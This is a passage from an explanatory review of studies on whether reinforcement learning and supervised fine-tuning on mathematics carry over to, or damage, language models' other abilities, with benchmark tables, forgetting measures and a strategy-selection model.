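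Contamination can look like transfer when training also changes how a model presents its answers. Suppose a base model has memorised the answer to a chemistry question but tends to ramble without stating it clearly. Training only on mathematics teaches the model to finish with a clear answer, so it now gives the one it memorised. Its chemistry score rises, although it has not become better at chemistry.

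Training data can also overlap with the tests more directly. A large mathematics dataset may include physics questions or logic puzzles that resemble those in a test of reasoning outside mathematics. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher model's solutions, the model being trained may learn facts that the teacher has memorised. Contamination can also make scores in different fields correlate across models, because a developer who collects more web text is likely to pick up more test questions in every subject.

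The AIME scores show how hard it is to detect whether a model has memorised test questions. The 2024 questions had been online for more than a year when Alibaba released Qwen3. None of the models that Huan and colleagues tested scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, and the RL model scored 55.7 in 2024 and 38.0 in 2025. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so would a harder exam in 2025.

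Huan and colleagues describe LiveCodeBench as free of contamination because its creators keep adding new problems. This prevents contamination only if the problems are more recent than the model's training data, but the researchers used the second version, which later models may have seen. They do not discuss contamination in the other eleven tests. Outsiders can't search Qwen3's pretraining text for the questions because Alibaba has not published it. They could instead test the model on new questions, or on old ones with the numbers and names changed, and see whether its scores fall.

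Contamination in pretraining is unlikely to explain the difference between SFT and RL in this experiment, because all three models started with the same parameters and so with the same memorised answers. It could explain the difference only if one method made those answers easier to produce. It casts more doubt on claims about the size of the gains over the base model.

### Chance differences

Huan and colleagues trained one model with each method. A second RL run on the same problems would give somewhat different scores, because the model would write different solutions and learn from those. Researchers usually account for this variation by repeating the training with several seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. Zouak and colleagues, for example, averaged results from four training runs in their study of counterexamples.

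Huan and colleagues repeated some of the tests, averaging ten attempts at each AIME exam and three at MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. This reduces the effect of luck in answering but not in training. Each AIME exam also has only 30 questions, so the RL model's one-point lead over thinking SFT on the 2025 exam amounts to less than a third of a question. Its 1.8-point lead on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, amounts to between three and four questions. Neither result shows that RL is better. The 37-point difference on HaluEval is far too large to dismiss as a matter of a few questions, although it may still come from format.

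### Which conclusions hold up

There is solid evidence that SFT on a teacher's solutions harmed the models' performance on non-reasoning tasks. Both SFT models declined on all four tests, so the finding does not depend on the index or on any single test. The experiment does not show how much of the decline came from lost knowledge and how much came from answering in an unsuitable style.

RL also did better than SFT outside mathematics in this experiment. It led the better SFT model by 8 to 37 points on the non-reasoning tests and by 17 points in programming. Its lead was small in science and medicine, and it was slightly behind in planning. The claim that RL does less damage is therefore much better supported than the claim that it improves reasoning in general.

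The RL model probably gained something beyond format. It improved by 10.9 points in programming and 15.1 in science, from base scores already well above zero. It is uncertain whether other models would benefit as much. Hu (2025) found in *Breaking Barriers* that RL brings substantial gains on tasks similar to the training data, but these gains carry over inconsistently and can vanish where the reasoning pattern differs.

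The published TI values are too unstable for ranking models or estimating how much of a gain in mathematics carries over. The RL model's value of 29.3, for example, depends mostly on one test of conversation, so it is weak evidence that 29 per cent of any mathematical improvement will appear in everyday tasks.

In the version of their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Huan and colleagues still report that RL models transfer better than SFT models, but they now attribute this to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it has written itself. They say that on-policy training helps whether the signal comes from RL or from supervised learning. If they are right, a developer could avoid much of the damage without RL by fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions instead of a teacher's.

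## Later experiments on training with mathematics alone

Huan and colleagues ran their controlled experiment on one base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics problems from the same collection, and their results were much less clear-cut.

### One set of problems, two models

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which Huan and colleagues had also used, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model that Google had already instruction-tuned. Each RL run used GRPO on 48,000 problems for 200 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, for a total of about 1.6 million answers and roughly two passes through the problems. For SFT, both models trained on 40,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The learning rate for SFT was again fifty times the rate for RL.

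All scores in the table are percentages. The "RL + code" column gives scores for a version of Qwen trained on the same mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems.

| Test | Qwen, base | RL | RL + code | SFT | Gemma, before | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | | | | |
| MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
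| AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 25.2 | 31.4 | 48.7 | 17.4 | 21.8 | 23.9 |
| OMEGA | 11.4 | 17.7 | 25.1 | 21.3 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| **Programming** | | | | | | | |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| CodeContests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 11.9 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
| DELTA | 11.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| **Knowledge and planning** | | | | | | | |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
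| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| HeadQA | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Science | 42.2 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| **General** | | | | | | | |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
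| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 29.4 | 21.0 | 24.7 | 3.9 | 27.3 | 25.6 | 6.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 74.0 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |

ToolUse checks whether a model calls a software tool in exactly the required form. WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest measure how accurately it refuses unsafe requests.

On eight of the fourteen tests outside mathematics, RL on mathematics alone raised one model's score and lowered the other's. In planning (ACPBench), Qwen gained 11.8 points and Gemma lost 4.3. In tool use, Qwen lost 8.2 points and Gemma gained 9.3. Cheng and colleagues conclude that success in the training domain does not reliably predict results in other domains.

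However, the two models differed in more than their family. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, and its average in mathematics rose by only about 2 points, compared with 12 for Qwen. Its OMEGA score fell slightly. Some of the changes in opposite directions were also tiny, such as +0.9 and −0.5 on HeadQA, and the researchers give no scores from repeated training runs. Both models improved greatly at conversation (CoQA) and declined on IFEval, HaluEval and the two refusal tests, although Gemma lost less than two points on each of those four tests.

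The Qwen run closely repeats the experiment by Huan and colleagues, using the same base model and nearly the same problems, and eleven tests appear in both. Their RL model improved on all eleven. The model from the Qwen run fell by 6.6 points on IFEval and 6.7 on HaluEval, and it reached only 33.1 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 55.7 per cent for theirs. The Qwen run therefore only partly reproduced the finding that RL on mathematics leaves other abilities intact.

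The planning scores also support the suspicion that answer format explained most of the 55-point gain on ACPBench in the earlier experiment. The two RL models scored about the same on that test, but Cheng and colleagues measured the base model's score at 54.3 per cent, while Huan and colleagues had measured it at 10.7 per cent.

### When imitation did better

The Qwen SFT model beat the RL model on all four mathematics tests, by 30 points on AIME 2024. It also scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, with 56.1 per cent compared with 47.3, a difference of about seventeen questions. In the earlier experiment, RL had scored slightly higher than SFT on that test.

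SFT still did far more damage overall. Qwen's scores fell on ten of the fourteen outside tests and Gemma's fell on all fourteen. Cheng and colleagues suggest that SFT harmed Qwen less because Qwen's teacher came from the same model family. Some of the lowest scores probably reflect unusable replies more than lost knowledge. Both SFT models scored zero on HaluEval, far below chance. They also reasoned at length before answering, and the researchers cut off replies at 4,096 tokens on the Science and ToolUse tests.

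Some of the RL model's errors were more substantial than this. In one HaluEval item, the question is which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*, and the background places *Arthur's Magazine* in the 1840s. The models had to judge whether the answer "First for Women" was a hallucination. The Qwen base model correctly answered yes, while the RL model answered no. Both used the required format, so the RL model's error was in its judgement.

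In a ToolUse example, the task was to request five facts about axolotls. The base model made one correct call to the tool. The RL model made the same call but did not stop afterwards. It generated a request for the tool's output, made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so its answer was marked wrong.

### Predicting scores later in training

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether early scores could predict later ones. They fitted two curves to Qwen's results up to step 200, continued the training to step 350, which nearly doubled the total computing power used, and compared the new scores with the curves. The log-linear curve is

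R(C) = R₀ + b × ln(C / C_ref),

and the log-sigmoid curve is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the predicted score, R₀ is the base model's score and C is the amount of training so far. On the first curve, each doubling of training adds the same number of points, without limit. The second curve levels off at a ceiling A and is halfway there when C equals C_mid. The remaining constants, b, C_ref and B, come from the fit.

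For the mathematics-only run on AIME 2024, with training measured in steps, the first curve has fitted values of b = 7.83 points and C_ref = 16.5. The second has A = 37.9, C_mid = 77.3 and B = 1.61. Both curves give about 34 per cent at step 200, but at step 350 the first predicts 38.2 per cent and the second 36.0. The early results fit both curves almost equally well, so they are little help in choosing between them.

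Later mathematics scores stayed close to the predictions, but programming and planning scores were less predictable and had been noisier even during the first 200 steps. The curves accounted for at least 92 per cent of the variation in each mathematics test, but only about 85 to 88 per cent in LiveCodeBench and ACPBench. For LiveCodeBench, the log-sigmoid fit gave a ceiling of 100 per cent and a halfway point at around 20,000 steps, a hundred times as many as the data covered. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading such a ceiling as a real limit on performance.

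Which curve fit better also depended on the training data. The mathematics-only run followed the log-linear curve more closely. Scores in the run that included programming problems began to level off, so the log-linear curve increasingly overestimated them.

This result is useful for someone managing a training run, but the forecast is modest. Each curve predicted later scores on a test from earlier scores on the same test. The researchers did not predict programming scores from mathematics scores, and their predictions extended only about twice as far as the data.

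### Separating the subject from the reward

If training on mathematics improves a model's programming, the mathematics may be responsible, or RL on almost any subject might have had the same effect. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by varying the training prompts and the reward independently.

In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, using the same RL algorithm and number of steps. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions in many subjects collected from the web, or ordinary chat requests, such as one for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model, a language model trained on human preferences to score a whole reply. The reward model never saw a reference answer.

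| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 38.9 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
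| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 45.5 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics, SFT | 65.8 | 14.8 | 10.1 | 62.2 | 49.6 | 5.2 | 25.5 |

HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard contain open-ended requests, and another language model judges whether each reply is better than one from an older OpenAI model.

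Training with chat prompts worked almost as well as training with mathematics on one mathematics test and one programming test. On MATH-500, the mathematics test, chat training reached 79.2 per cent and mathematics training 79.8. On HumanEval, the programming test, they reached 82.3 and 82.9. Only 4.4 per cent of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training had a clearer advantage on the hard AIME problems and on MBPP, another programming test.

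Mathematics training and chat training each raised HumanEval scores by 24 points, which weakens a common argument for transfer. Many of the chat prompts were about technology and computing, but much of the improvement probably comes from something that RL brings out whatever the subject.

Part of the effect on programming scores comes from learning the response format. After one pass through the prompts, the model trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 7.3 per cent on HumanEval, compared with 58.5 for the base model, but it later recovered to above 80. Yin and colleagues attribute these early swings mostly to how quickly each model learned the format. They make a better case that the gains in mathematics came from improved reasoning. On MATH-500, mistakes in reasoning fell from 26.6 per cent of answers to about 20 per cent, while correctly reasoned answers in the wrong format had been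 rare from the start.

Results on open-ended requests depended much more on the training. Switching from a verifier to a reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with mathematics prompts and 12.7 with web questions. Training on chat prompts with a reward model gave the highest score. More data did not make up for using a verifier. General-Reasoner-4B, which its developers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

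Even so, mathematics with a verifier raised AlpacaEval 2 from 4.3 to 29.9 per cent, a surprisingly large gain for training that never rewarded good conversation. The gain was much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its HumanEval score from 54.9 to 56.7, whereas chat training with a reward model raised AlpacaEval 2 to 35.1. The difference suggests that the base model gained so much because mathematics problems can teach a model to answer properly, which an instruction-tuned model has much less need to learn.

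The scores also depend on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 for chat training and from 29.9 to 8.9 for mathematics training. Chat training stayed ahead, but by 13 points instead of 31. The pattern also held for Qwen3-8B-Base and with smaller reward models. Yin and colleagues repeated the training for only one configuration, and its two GPQA-Diamond scores differed by 4 points, so most of the differences on that benchmark could be variation between runs.

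The researchers limit their claims to single replies of bounded length from models that do not reason at length before answering. They did not test longer reasoning or tasks in which a model takes many actions over time. OpenAI's and Google's results at the IMO came from models that reasoned for hours, so this experiment provides little evidence about those results.

### Following instructions

A model can solve a problem correctly and still ignore the user's instructions, such as to answer in Chinese or avoid commas. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called MathIF to measure this. It has 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three extra instructions that a program can check.

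The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models. They used about 40,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning (RL), and for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) they used 18,000 solutions from a larger reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each model followed every instruction.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
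| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 |

All twelve trained versions followed instructions less well than the models they started from, although eleven improved in mathematics. The consistency is persuasive, but most of the changes are small. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, RL reduced the number of fully correct responses from 42 to 40. Only Qwen2.5-7B started with much ability to follow instructions, and its count fell from 67 to 44 with RL and to 33 with SFT.

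Longer reasoning seems to be part of the reason instruction following gets worse. Fu and colleagues gave further RL to a small reasoning model that had followed all the instructions on 17.1 per cent of prompts. When they capped its responses at about 1,000 tokens, this rose to 19.1 per cent, but its mathematics average fell from 36.1 to 28.7. With a cap of about 8,000 tokens, instruction following fell to 14.3 per cent and the mathematics average rose to 39.8.

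The ability to follow instructions is often still there. The researchers took Qwen3-32B, a finished model, and repeated the instructions at the end of its reasoning, just before the answer. The share of prompts on which it followed all the instructions rose from 43.8 to 59.3 per cent, although its accuracy in mathematics fell from 70.0 to 63.8 per cent. The reminder would not have helped if the model had lost the ability.

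### Admitting ignorance

Competition problems always have an answer, so a model trained only on them never learns when to decline. To test the effect, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, each on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They told each model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

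They then asked unanswerable questions. In one, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem said the numbers start at 1, but the altered version leaves this out, so many lists fit. After ordinary RL, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" to 30 per cent of 600 unanswerable word problems before training and to 8 per cent afterwards. The rate fell in all four models.

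This happens because a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score 0, so guessing never lowers the score. The incentive would change if some training problems were unanswerable and saying so scored 1. If a model assigns probability q to a problem being unanswerable, and probability p to getting it right if it is answerable, then attempting an answer scores (1 − q) × p on average and "I don't know" scores q. Declining is better whenever q is greater than (1 − q) × p. In ordinary mathematics training q is always zero, so declining is never better.

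Replacing 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones changed the behaviour of three of the four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems, but its score fell from 90 to 85 per cent on the school problems in GSM8K and from 57 to 50 per cent on a harder competition. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, changed little until about 30 per cent of the training problems were unanswerable.

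The effect also extended to factual questions. On SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions such as where all the aliens are, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent after ordinary RL. Shi and colleagues see this as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But all the answerable questions in their evaluation were mathematical, so the model could equally have learned to decline most questions outside mathematics. They acknowledge that the benefits still need testing in areas such as law and medicine. A fair test there would include ordinary questions that the model can answer.

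### Invented facts, safety and other losses

It is less clear whether training for reasoning makes models invent more facts. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites some researchers who find that a complete course of SFT followed by RL reduces such errors, and others who find that RL often increases them even after SFT.

The recipe can cause problems when developers apply it to factual questions. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models remembered false statements they had made up during training, with recall of them rising by 4.83 per cent on average. The effect was strongest for the hardest questions and occurred even when a model later corrected itself. Training on mathematics problems would not necessarily have this effect.

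The evidence on safety is also mixed. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that RL with a verifier can improve reasoning without weakening a model's safeguards. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen's refusal accuracy fell by about 8 points on both safety tests, and Gemma's by less than 2. Qwen3-14B-Base had not been instruction-tuned, so its results are a poor guide to how the training would affect a finished product. Gemma's results are a better guide, but Gemma also learned much less mathematics.

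Two further studies found losses in other abilities. According to *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025), SFT on mathematics problems alone lowered scores on nearly all general reasoning tests, while continued pretraining and fine-tuning on a wider range of scientific material generally did better. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that the performance of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, dropped by 7 per cent on perception after training only on rewards for reasoning.

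### Small models and short runs

The table brings together the main results of each study that trained models on mathematics or reasoning alone.

| Study | Model | Training | What rose | What fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | RL, 48,000 problems | Mathematics, science, planning, conversation, two of three programming tests | Instruction following, spotting false claims, tool use, refusals |
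| Cheng and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B-IT | RL, same problems | Mathematics (slightly), conversation, tool use | Ten of fourteen outside tests, most by under 5 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Both | SFT, 40,000 solutions | Mathematics (mixed for Gemma); science, planning for Qwen | Most other tests, often severely |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | RL, 5,000 problems | Mathematics, programming, open-ended replies | None of the tests shown |
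| Fu and colleagues | Four Qwen2.5 models, 1.5B–7B | SFT and RL, up to 40,000 problems | Mathematics in 11 of 12 versions | Instruction following in all 12 |
| Shi and colleagues | Three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RL, 40,000 problems | Mathematics | Admissions of ignorance |
| *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* | Two language models | SFT on mathematics problems | Mathematics | Nearly all general reasoning tests |
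| *Beyond Reasoning Gains* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RL on reasoning only | Reasoning | Perception |

The models with a size listed in the table have at most 14 billion parameters, and most belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The training runs were also short. Each run by Yin and colleagues took 20 to 27 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for one hour), and the longest runs by Cheng and colleagues took only thousands. Developers of leading models use far more computing power, so their models could show larger gains outside mathematics, larger losses, or both.

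The damage might be smaller in larger models, as results from the audit by Huan and colleagues weakly suggested, but two pairs of fairly small models are too little evidence for a conclusion about frontier models.

Frontier developers also rarely train on mathematics alone. They include code, conversation and safety training, and they can test for lost abilities and add data to restore them, as Shi and colleagues did with unanswerable problems. A finished model that follows instructions well may therefore have lost some of that ability during mathematics training and regained it later, or it may never have lost it. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the model's final scores. They would need versions saved before and after the mathematics stage.

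## Why some gains carry over and others do not

RL on the same mathematics problems improved Qwen's planning and harmed its tool use, but harmed Gemma's planning and improved its tool use. Researchers have three main explanations for such results. RL may change a model so little that most of its other skills remain intact. It may change which approach the model uses, helping on tasks where that approach works and hurting on others. Or it may mostly bring out skills the model already had from pretraining. All three could be true, since they account for different parts of the results.

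### Small changes and KL divergence

To measure how far training has moved a model, researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, for the same possible outputs x:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

Suppose a model solves a problem by approach A half the time and by approach B the other half. If training leaves these probabilities unchanged, the KL divergence is zero. If training raises A to 60 per cent, the divergence of the old probabilities from the new ones is 0.02, and if it raises A to 90 per cent, the divergence is 0.51. Measuring the divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones instead would change the last figure to 0.37. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the formula averages over outputs drawn from the first distribution, so swapping the two changes which outputs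 count most.

Huan and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far two of their models had moved from the base model. For the RL model, the divergence was 0.084 on MATH-500 and 0.019 on the instruction-following test IFEval. For the SFT model trained on non-thinking solutions, it was 0.372 and 0.283. The RL model had therefore changed mostly on mathematics, whereas the SFT model had changed about three-quarters as much on ordinary instructions as on mathematics problems.

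RL also changed token rankings less than SFT did. Researchers had each trained model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token at that point. The average difference in rank was 0.98 for RL and 10.6 for non-thinking SFT. When asked for a resignation email, the RL model changed the ranking of 14 tokens and an SFT model changed 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The SFT model's reply was also far longer, so the raw counts exaggerate the gap.

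A third measurement fits the explanation less well. Huan and colleagues reduced the activity inside each network to two coordinates and measured how far the average point had moved. On non-reasoning tasks, it moved 36.9 units for RL, 38.2 for thinking SFT and 113.7 for non-thinking SFT. But thinking SFT did the most damage on those tasks, even though it moved the point hardly further than RL did and only about a third as far as non-thinking SFT. Movement inside the network is therefore a poor guide to what a model has forgotten.

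### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested many possible predictors of forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for both RL and SFT, and tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, programming and instruction following. They compared models that had learned the new task equally well, so that a method would not seem to cause less forgetting only because it had taught less. RL left scores on the unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply in the mathematics experiment, where even small gains in mathematics came with large losses elsewhere.

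Training enough language models to find the cause would have been expensive, so the researchers built a small version of the problem. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, asking only whether each was odd or even, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network had many correct ways to respond.

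Suppose the network assigns a handwritten 4 probabilities of 0.6 for "4", 0.2 for "8" and 0.2 for "7". RL rewards both "4" and "8". If the network drops "7" and keeps the other two in proportion, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old is 0.22. An SFT teacher might happen to label every even image "8". Copying that teacher also gives perfect accuracy, but the divergence is 1.61.

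Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, RL converges on the perfectly accurate solution closest to the starting model. In the digit experiment, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. Changes in the network's parameters accounted for 34 to 58 per cent, and changes in its internal activity for 52 to 55 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

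The best evidence that distance matters more than the training method is an experiment in which SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. The researchers used labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence, such as the 0.75 and 0.25 in the example. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also did about as well as RL.

### Learning from a model's own answers

RL keeps a model close to its starting point because it trains on answers that the model already gives fairly often. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this by training a model only on its own correct answers, without penalising the wrong ones. Forgetting was about as low as with ordinary RL. A method that did penalise wrong answers, but took its examples from other models, caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. The protection therefore came from training on the model's own current answers rather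 than from penalising mistakes.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with larger models. They trained Llama and Qwen models on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic game (Countdown), then tested each model on the other two tasks, on mathematics problems and on refusing unsafe requests. The SFT solutions came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows changes in percentage points, where a negative loss is a small improvement.

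| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

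Many RL programs penalize moving away from the starting model, but removing this penalty made little difference to these results, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with SFT forgot much less when they wrote a fresh set of solutions at the start of each pass through the problems, so developers may be able to avoid much of the damage without RL.

Chen and colleagues also report a result that the KL explanation does not easily account for. They had each model write solutions once, before training, and then fine-tuned it on the correct ones. In theory, discarding a model's wrong answers gives the probability distribution closest to the original among those that produce only correct answers. Yet these models forgot a great deal, probably because repeated training on a fixed sample pushes a model well past that distribution, towards the particular solutions in the sample.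 They also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting does not always hold in their experiments.

In one theoretical account, whether RL forgets less than SFT depends on the shape of the model's output distribution. If the distribution has two hills, one for existing knowledge and one for the new task, SFT spreads probability to cover all the new examples and takes some of it from the old hill. RL can move the new hill into place and leave the old one alone. But if there is only one hill, RL has to move all of it and forgets slightly more than SFT. The researchers who proposed this account think real models are more like the two-hill version, which is plausible but hard to check.

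Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both used a learning rate fifty times higher for SFT than for RL, so their results don't separate the effect of the training method from that of the learning rate. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for SFT on a model's own solutions, the model forgot less but also learned less, even with five times as many passes through the data. The high learning rate therefore probably caused some of the damage in the mathematics experiments, but a lower one would also have reduced learning.

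Small changes to a model during mathematics training can explain why it keeps its old skills, but not why it gains new ones, since a model that didn't change at all would forget nothing and learn nothing. The size of the changes also doesn't indicate which skills will get worse. Chen and colleagues averaged losses across several tests, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another, as happened in the experiments on Qwen and Gemma.

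### Choosing a different approach

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for both gains and losses. They compared how Qwen3-14B-Base solved 240 problems before and after RL on mathematics, with 16 attempts at each problem. A language model sorted the attempts by their main idea, ignoring differences in notation and arithmetic mistakes. The average number of approaches per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

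One programming problem asks for the smallest difference between two numbers in a list that are at least a certain distance apart. Before RL, eight of the 16 attempts kept a sorted list and searched it efficiently, six compared pairs one by one, and two sorted the positions by value. After RL, all 16 used the efficient search.

In 12.7 per cent of its answers, the RL model also used approaches that had not appeared in the base model's attempts at the same problem. These approaches were not necessarily new to the model, because a base model that uses an approach 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of never using it in 16 attempts.

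Cheng and colleagues describe this process with a mathematical model that has two stages. The language model first picks a strategy z for a problem x, and then works out an answer y using that strategy:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z).

RL makes strategies that succeed on the training problems more likely. The change carries over to a new problem x′ according to the following equation:

π_t(z | x′) ∝ π_0(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [π_t(z | xᵢ) / π_0(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ).

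π_0 is the probability of a strategy before training, and π_t is its probability after an amount of training t. For each training problem xᵢ, the fraction in brackets is the factor by which the strategy's probability has changed. The exponent c(x′, xᵢ), called the feature overlap, measures how similarly the network represents the new problem and that training problem. The equation multiplies these effects together (∏), and the results must then be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1 (∝).

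Take one training problem and two strategies. RL raises the probability of strategy A from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers that of B from 0.5 to 0.1, so A becomes 1.8 times as likely and B 0.2 times. On a new problem, the model starts with probabilities of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, and the overlap is 0.5. An exponent of 0.5 is a square root, so the unscaled values are

- A: 0.3 × √1.8 ≈ 0.402
- B: 0.7 × √0.2 ≈ 0.313.

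Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B. The same training can therefore produce transfer or forgetting, depending on which strategy is right for the new problem. Assuming the model carries out the strategy correctly, accuracy rises from 30 to 56 per cent if A is right and falls from 70 to 44 per cent if B is right.

The probabilities on the new problem would not change if the overlap were zero, while an overlap of 1 would raise the probability of A to 0.79. Greater similarity therefore makes the effect larger, but not more likely to be helpful. If training continued until the model always used A on the training problem, any positive overlap would also push the probability of A towards 1 on the new problem, and the model would become unable to do a task that needed B.

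The same theory suggests why SFT does more damage. Suppose two strategies, A and C, both solve the training problems, and a model starts with probabilities of 0.4 for A, 0.2 for C and 0.4 for a strategy that fails. RL removes the failing strategy and keeps the ratio of the other two the same, so A ends at 0.67 and C at 0.33. If the teacher's solutions use only C, SFT pushes the probability of A towards zero. On a similar new task that needs A, the RL model improves and the SFT model fails. A teacher from the student's own model family is more likely to use strategies the student already tends to use, which may explain why Qwen lost less than Gemma.

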